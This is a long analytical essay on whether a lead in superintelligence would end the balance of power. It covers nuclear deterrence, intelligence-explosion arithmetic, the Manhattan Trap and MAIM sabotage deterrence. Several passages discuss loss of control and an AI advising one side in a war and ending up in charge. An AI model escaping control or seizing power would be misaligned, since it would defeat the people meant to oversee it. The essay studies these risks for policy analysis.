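A more serious problem is that most of this evidence comes from wars between opponents of similar ability. Ukraine and Russia can counter each other's inventions because each understands what the other has built and can make something comparable. Weisiger recognises that wars between unequal opponents end differently. He takes the 2003 invasion of Iraq to prove that an army unprepared for modern battle should not fight an elite opponent, and he expects AI to widen that gap. He expects smaller gains against an advanced army without AGI, partly because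 AI well short of AGI would already provide many of the benefits of speed. That is plausible if AGI is about as capable as people. But if the attacker had superintelligence, today's best armies might be as badly outmatched as Iraq's was, and evidence from evenly matched wars cannot rule that out.

Weisiger considers cyberwar the field where AGI would most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. Russia has had every reason to use its full range of cyberattacks against Ukraine and has not disabled Ukrainian society. Governments can also *air-gap* their most important systems, keeping them physically disconnected from outside networks, and Weisiger says an AGI would have no reliable way around this. An air gap makes an attack slower and less certain, but not impossible. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached Iranian centrifuges whose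 control systems were not connected to the internet.

Fearon is less sure about cyberwarfare than about the rest of his argument. He writes that if only one side could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling the other side's sensors and command systems, its conventional forces could gain a large advantage, at least for a time. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides had similar abilities, he expects the effect to slightly favor peace, because neither could be sure that its own systems would work and both would hesitate to start anything complicated.

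### Limited wars and political will

An army can win battles without achieving its government's goals. Weisiger points out that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Iraq and Afghanistan despite its military strength. He doubts that AI-written propaganda would have changed this, because no wording can persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. People might even resist an occupier more stubbornly if they suspected that AI wrote all its conciliatory messages.

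Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the term "AGI realism" for the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the United States must lead in building it. Critics of this view reply that most wars are limited. Governments commit only part of their strength, for aims well short of total victory, and stop when those aims no longer seem worth fighting for. The United States spent twenty years and about $2.3 trillion in Afghanistan, with better technology than the Taliban in every category, and the Taliban returned to power in 2021. An all-out American effort might have defeated them, but no administration thought Afghanistan was worth that effort.

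This is a good objection to the idea that a lead in AI would settle every dispute. But voters lose the will to fight partly because soldiers die and the money seems wasted, and an army made up largely of machines could reduce both losses. Iraq and Afghanistan also show how hard it is to govern a conquered country, but a state seeking dominance over another great power might only want to disarm it. American forces did that quickly in Iraq, taking Baghdad about three weeks after the invasion began.

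The balance of power also depends more on the rare war in which one great power tries to break another than on the typical war. Limited wars are poor evidence of how such a war would go, because the attacker would be willing to make much greater sacrifices.

### Why a nuclear-armed state would stay dangerous to invade

Until nuclear weapons existed, Fearon explains, an attacker usually had to defeat a country's army before it could devastate the country. Nuclear weapons can reach cities while the defending army is still in the field, or after it has collapsed. A state losing on the battlefield can therefore still inflict more damage than the invader will accept.

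He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger and more skilful side tends to win even if it cares less about the prize. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks. Each side can raise the chance of nuclear war, or even use a few nuclear weapons, to show how much it cares. North Korea would lose a conventional war against the United States. But Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so he can outbid them by accepting more risk to keep it.

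Superintelligence would make a state better at fighting. It might supply drone swarms, faster economic growth and new ways of hurting people at a distance. Fearon argues that none of these would stop a nuclear-armed rival from bargaining by threatening nuclear attack. To remove that threat, a state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. He considers both unlikely, since the rival could hide its weapons, add decoys or smuggle bombs across the border.

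Nuclear deterrence protects only the interests for which a state would plausibly risk nuclear war, which do not include every island or disputed border. Fearon accepts that AI-improved targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A great power might therefore lose a lot even if it were safe from conquest.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, objects that the obstacles to a disarming attack have held because overcoming them cost too much, and that a large AI lead could lower that cost. The argument relies on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building a shield will run out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million,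 the advantage shifts to the side building the shield.

Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but his example needs interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold fall would only make the two prices equal. At two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up between about half and 70 percent of spending, so doing all of that work for free would make a rocket two or three times cheaper. The rest of the saving would have to come from parts and manufacturing. Pimpale expects savings there too, because much of the price of a specialised part pays for design and testing, but they are harder to predict. He is still right that a limit that depends on cost is less secure than one that depends on physics, and that it could weaken for one side only.

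Rapid AI progress could also weaken nuclear deterrence. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, nuclear deterrents have survived partly through luck and partly because each improvement in weapons came slowly enough for rivals to respond. In the essay's hypothetical example, the United States acquires a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relies on bombers and has no nuclear submarine in service. The United States would have been tempted to strike first, and the Soviet Union to attack before that happened. A similar gap could open if AI compressed decades of weapons research into a few years. Nuclear weapons would then give a lagging state time to improve its defences, but that time would be useful only if the state had a strong AI industry of its own.

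On that reasoning, the essay concludes that an American attempt to overcome China's deterrent would probably fail, because China has such an industry. It is less optimistic about Russia, which might keep its missiles but become economically irrelevant until its political system collapsed, much as the Soviet Union's did. A leading state could also make many small demands, none worth a nuclear war, instead of one large one. Fearon would answer that the target can raise the risk of nuclear war over any demand it cares about enough. The essay concedes that nobody can predict which demand would go too far. That uncertainty makes gradual pressure dangerous for the stronger state, but it would not protect a target that never found the right moment to resist.

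Armed forces may also be slow to use what AI invents. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* argues that turning a breakthrough into tested equipment and military doctrine takes far longer than making the breakthrough. A leader attempting a disarming attack would also have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons, trusting that the AI had made no serious mistake. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress in AI could shrink the time that rivals have to adapt. The limit is therefore more likely to hold if rivals can adapt faster than a leader can prepare an attack.

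### What no intelligence could do

Fearon complains that debates about AI and strategy often turn into "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If someone suggests that AI could seize control of a country's nuclear command system, he replies that the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. The other person can then suggest that the AI could brainwash the people who run the system. Fearon has no answer to that, although he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five worst problems if a machine could do that. Similarly, if someone suggests that AI could build a perfect missile shield, the enemy could smuggle bombs in, unless AI could also detect all smuggling.

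Fearon says that if we assume AGI could provide every power that physics permits, governments should try to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to acquire it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. This is a problem for people who use extreme forecasts to justify an American lead, but it does not show that the forecasts are wrong. Fearon also allows the defender some inventive moves, such as hiding bombs on the seabed or in remote orbits, and these need the same scrutiny as the attacker's.

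He proposes several limits that would apply to any intelligence:

- Physics. No machine will make anything travel faster than light.
- Randomness. If a general privately flips a coin to choose between two attacks, no AI can know the result before the order goes out.
- Complexity. Nobody can say whether the United States and China will be at war in a given future year, because too many small events affect the outcome.
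- Missing information. There are no test data for a large nuclear attack. An AI could run simulations, but its owner would have trouble telling whether they were accurate.
- Coordination. A brilliant design for a weapon still requires factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* uses the physics of chaotic systems to argue that prediction has limits. In these systems, tiny uncertainties grow until they make a forecast useless. Better instruments can reduce some of these uncertainties, but they cannot eliminate thermal noise and quantum effects. Some important facts about the future are therefore impossible for any intelligence to predict.

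But people often succeed without accurate forecasts. A pilot cannot predict each gust of wind but can correct for it, and an AI that reacted faster than its enemy could do the same over a long campaign. A surprise attack on a nuclear arsenal leaves almost no chance to correct mistakes, because the first serious one may let the enemy destroy a city. The limit on prediction therefore protects nuclear deterrence more than it protects an army in the field.

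Coordination is the least secure of the five limits. Fearon argues that some problems of collective choice have no perfect solution, citing Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual preferences can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The difficulty arises because people disagree, so a workforce of AI systems that all pursued the same goal would have much less of it, or none. Fearon mentions such a workforce in a footnote about the danger of AI-enabled coups, but does not consider how it would affect this limit. For some years, people would probably still run the ministries, shipyards and armies through which any AI had to work, and they would slow it down. How long that lasted would depend on how much of the work their governments handed over to AI.

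### Leaders who do not believe in the limits

A prepared defence can stop an attacker who did not expect it to work, but the threat of nuclear retaliation prevents a war only if the attacker believes it beforehand. If a president wrongly concluded that AI had made a disarming attack possible and launched one, he would learn of his mistake only when the rival retaliated with its surviving missiles, and by then neither country could avoid a nuclear war.

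Karl Mueller gives more weight to leaders' expectations than to AI's real effects. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that competition over AI would lead to more wars only if it gave leaders a new motive to use force and they decided that force was a good idea despite the risks. Both could happen even if AI did not work as well as promised.

Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which went to war out of strategic desperation and brought disaster on itself. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. Still, he is fairly optimistic that great powers will avoid war with each other, since the damage would be obvious and leaders usually avoid risks they recognise as large. He worries more about small or secret attacks, such as sabotage, that seem to risk little and are hard to trace. A government might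 try one without intending to start a war, then end up in one when the other side discovered who was responsible.

Rehman warns in his Modern War Institute article that outsiders cannot see how far along a rival is. If so, a mistaken belief would be hard to correct. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's potential military benefits if its rival already feels insecure. But he notes that companies and individuals seeking investment have more influence over such expectations than the American government does.

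Writers with different views of what AI could do agree that leaders' beliefs could themselves be dangerous. Weisiger thinks that military AI would destabilise politics only if leaders accepted exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. Pimpale, who takes the threat to deterrence much more seriously, expects trouble before anyone builds weapons that could defeat it, because governments that came to doubt their deterrents would have reason to enlarge their arsenals, leave less time for decisions, and rely more on launching missiles as soon as their sensors reported an attack. Fearon thinks a planned first strike would be unlikely even if a leader believed that the odds had improved. He sees more risk in an intense crisis, when each side fears that the other is about to attack and wants to strike first.

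## The argument that the first state with superintelligence would end the balance of power

Weisiger and Fearon both assume that rivals will have time to copy a weapon, counter it or hide their own. People who expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate all the others think its rivals would not have that time. They expect AI systems to take over AI research and improve AI faster than people could. A country a few months ahead would then pull years ahead of its rivals in capability. Its AI systems would design new weapons, and automated factories would build them in huge numbers. The country could then disarm its rivals or outgrow them so far that their resistance no longer mattered.

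Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes the essay as widely read in the technology industry and government, and says Ivanka Trump publicly recommended it. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay. He therefore has a financial interest in people taking the forecast seriously, though that doesn't affect whether he is right.

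### What would count as a decisive lead

The term *decisive strategic advantage* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) summarises his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom asks whether a project with such an advantage would use it to form a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The singleton might be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a machine. An earlier paper, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), suggested that a singleton could form if whoever gained a decisive lead in AI used it to stop everyone else from catching up.

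World domination is hard to test for, so Pimpale proposes a narrower definition of decisive advantage. A state has one if it can keep advancing its own technology while stopping all others from developing anything stronger, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so. The second condition excludes weapons that a state would not be willing to use. A germ that killed 99 percent of humanity might give a terrorist group what it wanted, but a democratic government would never release it, even in retaliation, and so could not gain much by having it.

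Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most disputes while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. It might have a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure all at once, or drones far better than anyone else's. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to its will. Only a monopoly fits Bostrom's definition. Subnuclear dominance would greatly change the position of countries without nuclear weapons, but Fearon's argument about invading a nuclear-armed state would still hold.

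### How a small lead could grow

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would bring about an "intelligence explosion", according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. A machine good enough to design a better machine would produce one that was even better at designing machines, so each improvement could speed up the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a version of the argument based on many copies of one AI system. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the speed of a person and is copied 10,000 times, giving the equivalent of a million researchers. They consider what would follow if this sped up progress only tenfold, far less than the number of researchers might suggest. A decade of AI development would then fit into a year.

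The process speeds up or fades depending on how fast research gets harder. Suppose an AI company takes twelve months to make its software twice as good, so that the same chips can do twice as much research. Suppose also that each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last. With twice the research capacity, the company finishes the second doubling in nine months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2), and each later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The total time stays below 48 months, however many doublings there are. No real company could keep doubling forever, because it would run out of chips or ideas or reach physical limits, but progress before then would be very fast.

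If a rival follows the same path four months later, its software falls further behind the leader's even though the delay stays the same. At month 44 the leader has completed eight doublings and the follower six, so the leader's software is four times as good. At month 47 the leader has completed thirteen and the follower seven, so the leader's software is 64 times as good. This growing ratio is the basis for thinking that a modest lead could become an overwhelming one.

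If each doubling needed 2.5 times as much research as the one before it, the second would take 15 months and the third almost 19. Progress would slow, and four months would be a smaller and smaller fraction of a doubling.

The evidence does not yet show which of these is closer to the truth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but it relies on limited data and simplified models. Computing power may be a tighter constraint, because AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips. Nobody knows whether those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they must, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not sustain an explosion.

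Work that AI cannot do is another constraint. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates AI's *capability*, the share of research tasks it can perform, from its *efficiency*, how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks eventually limit the speed of research. For example, if AI instantly did the work that used to take up 80 percent of people's research time, and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 90 percent of the work by the same measure.

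### What AI could do by the autumn of 2026

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this figure at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. METR calculated that the figure had doubled every 89 days since 2024, although a correction in March lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026 it reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

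In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic gives a slower doubling time of about four months. Even at that rate, 16 hours would become 128 hours in a year, or a little over three working weeks. This makes automated research look much more plausible than it did when Aschenbrenner was writing. But running a research programme requires much more than succeeding at self-contained tasks half the time, including deciding which questions are worth asking and noticing when a result is wrong.

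AI research is partly automated, according to the laboratories' own figures. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. If that work took no time and the rest went at the old speed, research would go about 35 percent faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, because the work it leads still takes time. The 26 percent figure also relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

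In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

An outside test found a similar weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are not many, and the agents used a model that Anthropic has since replaced with stronger ones, but the results suggest that AI is learning to carry out research faster than it is learning to judge it.

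Tadepalli accepts that a form of self-improvement is already under way at AI companies but notes that the field has no agreed measure of research automation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* puts current productivity gains below the threshold for an explosion but says newer systems are probably approaching it. So the first step of the argument has begun, but the speed-up that the later steps need has not yet appeared.

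### The distance between American and Chinese models

A lead can grow only if somebody has one. In 2024 Aschenbrenner considered Chinese models comparable at best to those of second-tier American laboratories.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines results from many tests. SiliconANGLE reported that month that Xiaomi says its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 46.3, the highest of the Chinese models it compared. The gap is almost 12 points, but it was less than 7 against the models that led the index on 7 September, about two weeks before Anthropic launched Opus 5.5. Nobody can confidently convert these points into a lead in months. The comparison also leaves out unreleased systems that laboratories in either country use internally.

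American companies are ahead, but the size of their lead changes with each release, and how long it lasts will depend partly on secrecy. Aschenbrenner argues that China could obtain the most important algorithms by spying on American laboratories, whose security he regards as hopelessly weak. He thinks it could even steal an AI system that does AI research, copy it and begin its own intelligence explosion, perhaps with fewer safety checks. He presents this as a reason to lock down the laboratories, but it also weakens his forecast. If anyone who has a copy of that system can gain the decisive advantage, the leader would have to guard it better than any government has yet guarded a secret of comparable value.

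Pimpale also points out that Bostrom and others developed the idea of a decisive advantage when many of them expected AI to be a relatively compact program that might improve itself within hours. Today's systems need long training runs, so Pimpale expects the move from human level to strong superintelligence to take months or years. Several projects could then make that move at the same time, and none would have a massive lead. This is not reassuring if progress accelerates sharply near the end, as it does in the example of the two companies.

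A country would also need to keep its AI to itself. Grace observes that the world's AI systems together could far surpass humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different people would control different copies. Companies usually sell a new technology as widely as they can. American laboratories sell access to their models, and Xiaomi lets anyone download its models. A government that wanted a decisive lead would have to keep its country's most capable systems off the market, and the companies would lose the revenue that pays for their chips.

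### Four months ahead, with slow and fast factories

Weapons research differs from AI research because somebody eventually has to build something. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose a leader automates its research at month 0 and a follower does so at month 4, and each then does weapons research at ten times the old pace. By month 4, the leader has done research that would have taken 40 months at the old pace. If a new weapon takes exactly that much research to design, the leader finishes the design at month 4 and the follower at month 8. If building the factories and the first weapons then takes three years, the leader has its weapons at month 40 and the follower at month 44.

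| Time needed for production | Leader's first weapons | Follower's first weapons | Leader's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months for both | Month 40 | Month 44 | 4 months |
| 3.6 months for both | Month 7.6 | Month 11.6 | 4 months |
| 3.6 months for the leader, 36 for the follower | Month 7.6 | Month 44 | 36.4 months |
| 36 months for the leader, 24 for the follower | Month 40 | Month 32 | None: the follower is 8 months ahead |

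If factories are slow, the leader's enormous research advantage shrinks back to four months. The follower also has three years to notice the construction, prepare defences or try to steal the design.

If production becomes ten times faster for both sides, the leader still has a four-month head start but can do far more with it. A factory that would have made 4,000 drones in that time could make 40,000. The leader could also start a second, improved generation of weapons at month 7.6 and finish it at month 11.2, shortly before the follower finished its first. The follower's warning time would fall from three years to less than four months.

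The leader gains most if only its own production speeds up. Aschenbrenner expects something like this. He predicts that robots will automate physical labour and robot factories will multiply, producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. But ordinary factories have to build the first robots, and the country with the best AI may not have the most factories. Aschenbrenner also notes that China added roughly as much electrical generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. In the last row of the table, the follower is better at building things and fields its weapons first.

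A cyberweapon avoids the problem because it needs no factory. The leader in the example could use one at month 4, when the follower's automated research had only just begun. A short lead is therefore probably more dangerous in cyberspace than anywhere else, within the limits that Weisiger and Fearon describe. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligences might be enough on their own, through hacking, small drone swarms and biological weapons, but someone would still have to make the drones and biological weapons.

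The tenfold pace is a common forecast but not an established fact. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* mentions research based on interviews with AI researchers that put the possible speed-up at two to twenty times. A four-month lead would be worth eight months of progress at the old pace if research sped up twofold, and 80 months if it sped up twentyfold. Those interviews were about progress in AI, and weapons research could speed up less because engineers would still have to test missiles by firing them.

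### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's favourite historical case is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. According to *Situational Awareness*, the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce the same kind of victory.

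That is roughly consistent with research going ten times as fast, since two to three years would then produce 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. At that pace, however, a four-month lead would equal only a little over three years of progress. Research would have to go 60 times as fast for it to equal 20 years. Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of mere months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion were rapid. He is then assuming either that research would speed up much more than tenfold, or that the gap between human and superhuman minds would matter more than any number of years of ordinary progress. Both are possible, but the Gulf War is not evidence for them.

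The comparison also leaves out the production step. A lead in designs would not have helped American forces if they had not already bought their precision weapons and night sights in quantity and trained people to use them.

Hendrycks and colleagues make a more extreme comparison, suggesting that a state that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Readers discussing the same comparison under Grace's summary pointed out that the Spaniards had many local allies and brought diseases to which the Aztecs had no immunity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI would have allies too, and that it could advise one side in a human war and end up in charge when the fighting stopped. His reply makes conquest by a small force more plausible, but the AI's victory would not necessarily be a victory for the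 state that built it.

### From inventions to power

Historically, countries have taken a long time to make full use of inventions that affect the whole economy. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and working methods around them. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2023), which examines how electricity changed armed forces, argues that a general-purpose technology has broad military effects that arrive late because they depend on complementary inventions, skills and a strong industrial base.

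Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI's effects spread gradually, a state need not be at the technological frontier to remain competitive. Other countries can adopt AI too and keep rough military parity.

Ding's finding is the best historical reason to doubt that a lead of months in AI would become a lead of years in armaments. But it comes from technologies that people had to learn to use. Factory owners, for example, had to work out for themselves how to redesign their factories for electric motors. A superintelligence might do much of the redesigning, write the training manuals and run the new machines, so the adjustment could take far less time. The people in charge could still slow it down, though a frightened government can move quickly.

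CNAS argues, more practically, that a state with AGI would need it to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. An AI that can design an excellent submarine is worth little to a navy whose shipyards are full. The report lists five ways AGI could alter the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects that follow from the others. Some of these could weaken the country that has AGI. For example, if automation put millions of people out of work, a government that had expected supremacy abroad might have to deal with unrest at home.

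Economic growth could still give a state great power without a surprise attack. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Grace's summary of Bostrom, calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He considers this conceivable but unlikely. A large country would need a much smaller increase. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would overtake all other countries combined if its output slightly more than tripled while theirs stayed the same.

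Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could plausibly reach tens of percent a year. If the leader grew by 30 percent a year and everyone else by 3 percent, its economy would become larger than the rest of the world's combined in a little under five years. At 50 percent, it would take about three years. Rivals would see this happening and have those years to try to copy the technology, buy it or take it by force, though they might fail.

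A state can outgrow a rival without disarming it, as the United States has with North Korea. A leader that could not also neutralise nuclear retaliation would have something closer to dominance below the nuclear level. Aschenbrenner recognises that his conclusion requires more, and claims that superintelligence would probably make even a disarming attack on nuclear forces possible. The argument for a complete monopoly depends on that claim, however fast AI research moves.

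### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States should not race to build superintelligence, even if the first state to have it might rule the others. They grant the two assumptions that favour a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, want above all to survive and understand what is at stake. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

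A government that expected an American superintelligence to end its independence would have reason to attack or sabotage the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid such an attack. The rival might not understand the danger, but then there would be no race. The leader might keep its work secret, which seems unlikely for a project that needs vast data centres. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is close and neither side has time to spare for safety. Spying by the rival does not help the leader either, because a rival that can steal the results keeps pace, and one that cannot has more reason to attack.

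They also argue that, if the assumption is true, losing control of the AI would be both more likely and more harmful. A system that could defeat every other military would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Gaining an advantage over rivals who were also building AI would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave engineers little time to develop methods of control.

Finally, the few people in charge of a superintelligent system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies. Winning the race to build one could therefore end American democracy, even if the United States had entered the race to protect it.

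Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do so. This preference is absent from the Prisoner's Dilemma that Root uses to model the race. In their invented example, each state receives a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other receives 0.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival state holds back. A state's expected payoff is 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it races. Holding back is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above one-ninth. On these numbers, a government should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12 percent chance that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman say inspections need not be perfect.

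The result depends almost entirely on assigning a payoff of 2 to winning the race alone, a fifth of the payoff for mutual restraint. If winning alone were worth 12, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma again. The three dangers are supposed to justify the low payoff, so the argument depends on how likely they are.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, describes them as successive barriers that make winning "nearly impossible". But three barriers make success nearly impossible only if at least one of them is very high. A state with a 90 percent chance of getting past each barrier would have a 73 percent chance of getting past all three, and a state with a 70 percent chance at each would have a 34 percent chance. If a clean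 victory were worth 20 and a disaster nothing, the state with the better odds should race and the other should hold back. The original paper takes no position on how likely a loss of control would be, so it does not establish which of the two the United States resembles.

In one of the paper's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned only with survival would go ahead. The example leaves out the risk of war. If building superintelligence also carried a separate 15 percent chance of a ruinous war, the total risk would be 23.5 percent and the United States should stop. It should also stop if an agreement cut the chance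 of China building superintelligence to 5 percent. A government's choice could therefore depend on differences of a few percentage points in estimates that nobody knows how to make.

If states care above all about survival, as the paper assumes, then the loss of democracy is a weaker deterrent than it looks, because a state could survive as a dictatorship. Rulers of any kind would still worry about who controlled the superintelligence, and Chinese leaders might fear a coup by its operators as much as American leaders would.

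Even in a trust dilemma, two states that expect each other to race will both race, and racing will be each one's best response to the other. Katzke and Futerman believe inspections could create enough confidence to avoid this, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is in 2026, now that the companies closest to automated AI research sell AI to the public and use their own products to develop the next ones. An inspector who found a large data centre would still have to work out which of its activities were forbidden. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed fewer chips. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set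 up a channel for further talks, which is useful but gives neither state a way to check what the other is doing.

The Manhattan Trap argument therefore succeeds against the simplest case for racing. Anyone who says that superintelligence would be powerful enough to overwhelm every other state must also accept that rivals would have strong reasons to stop its development and that losing control of it could be fatal, so they cannot count victory as pure gain. The argument does not prove that racing is self-defeating. A government could accept both points and still race if it is confident of controlling its AI, doubts that its rival would dare to attack, and expects that rival to race anyway. But the argument gives that government good reason to examine its confidence, particularly since its rival may be making the same calculation.

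## The argument that fear of a rival's AI would produce a new kind of deterrence

Katzke and Futerman warn that a race to superintelligence would give rivals reason to attack the leading project. The prospect of such an attack might persuade governments not to race. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, base their idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this hope. They think great powers could keep one another from dominating the world with AI if each could wreck the others' attempts.

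### What a state fears and what it threatens

The argument starts from the fear that a rival might use a superintelligence to design weapons nobody could resist, or might lose control of it and endanger every country, including the rival's own allies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that promises would not help much, because Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use a superintelligence peacefully.

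They consider "intelligence recursion" the most alarming activity. By this they mean AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves, as opposed to today's research, in which AI assists people. It could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, so a frightened state would try to interrupt it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
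2. Hackers or bribed insiders secretly tamper with the training data or the model, so that the finished system performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, and the two countries approach a general war.

They expect that states would rarely need to physically attack data centres. Delaney adds more extreme possibilities, including frequent assassinations of AI researchers and a high-altitude nuclear explosion over the United States, with an electromagnetic pulse that would burn out electronics across much of the country.

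Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, even without a treaty, because these powers have both the motive and the means for sabotage. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is poor, and a determined state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. They think governments could make the situation less dangerous by building data centres far from cities, allowing inspections, and telling one another which projects they would not tolerate.

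But the threat of sabotage deters a state only if it changes the state's plans. Sabotage is already possible, and it is hard to find anyone it has deterred. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees little sign that either side thinks in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest with no approaching moment of defeat. American companies also say openly that they want to automate AI research, which MAIM should discourage.

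### Why the threat would have to be nearly certain to succeed

MAIM is meant to deter states from building AI that could give them dominance, whereas mutual assured destruction deterred them from firing missiles but let them build as many as they liked. MAIM also works mostly by denial, making a bid for dominance look likely to fail, while nuclear deterrence threatens punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore say that the victim need not know who sabotaged its project. A government that expects its training runs to keep failing has less reason to pay for them.

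Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, objects that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. He thinks peace held then because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems work differently and say they meant the comparison only as a teaching aid. They also expect less of MAIM, which would have to last only some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

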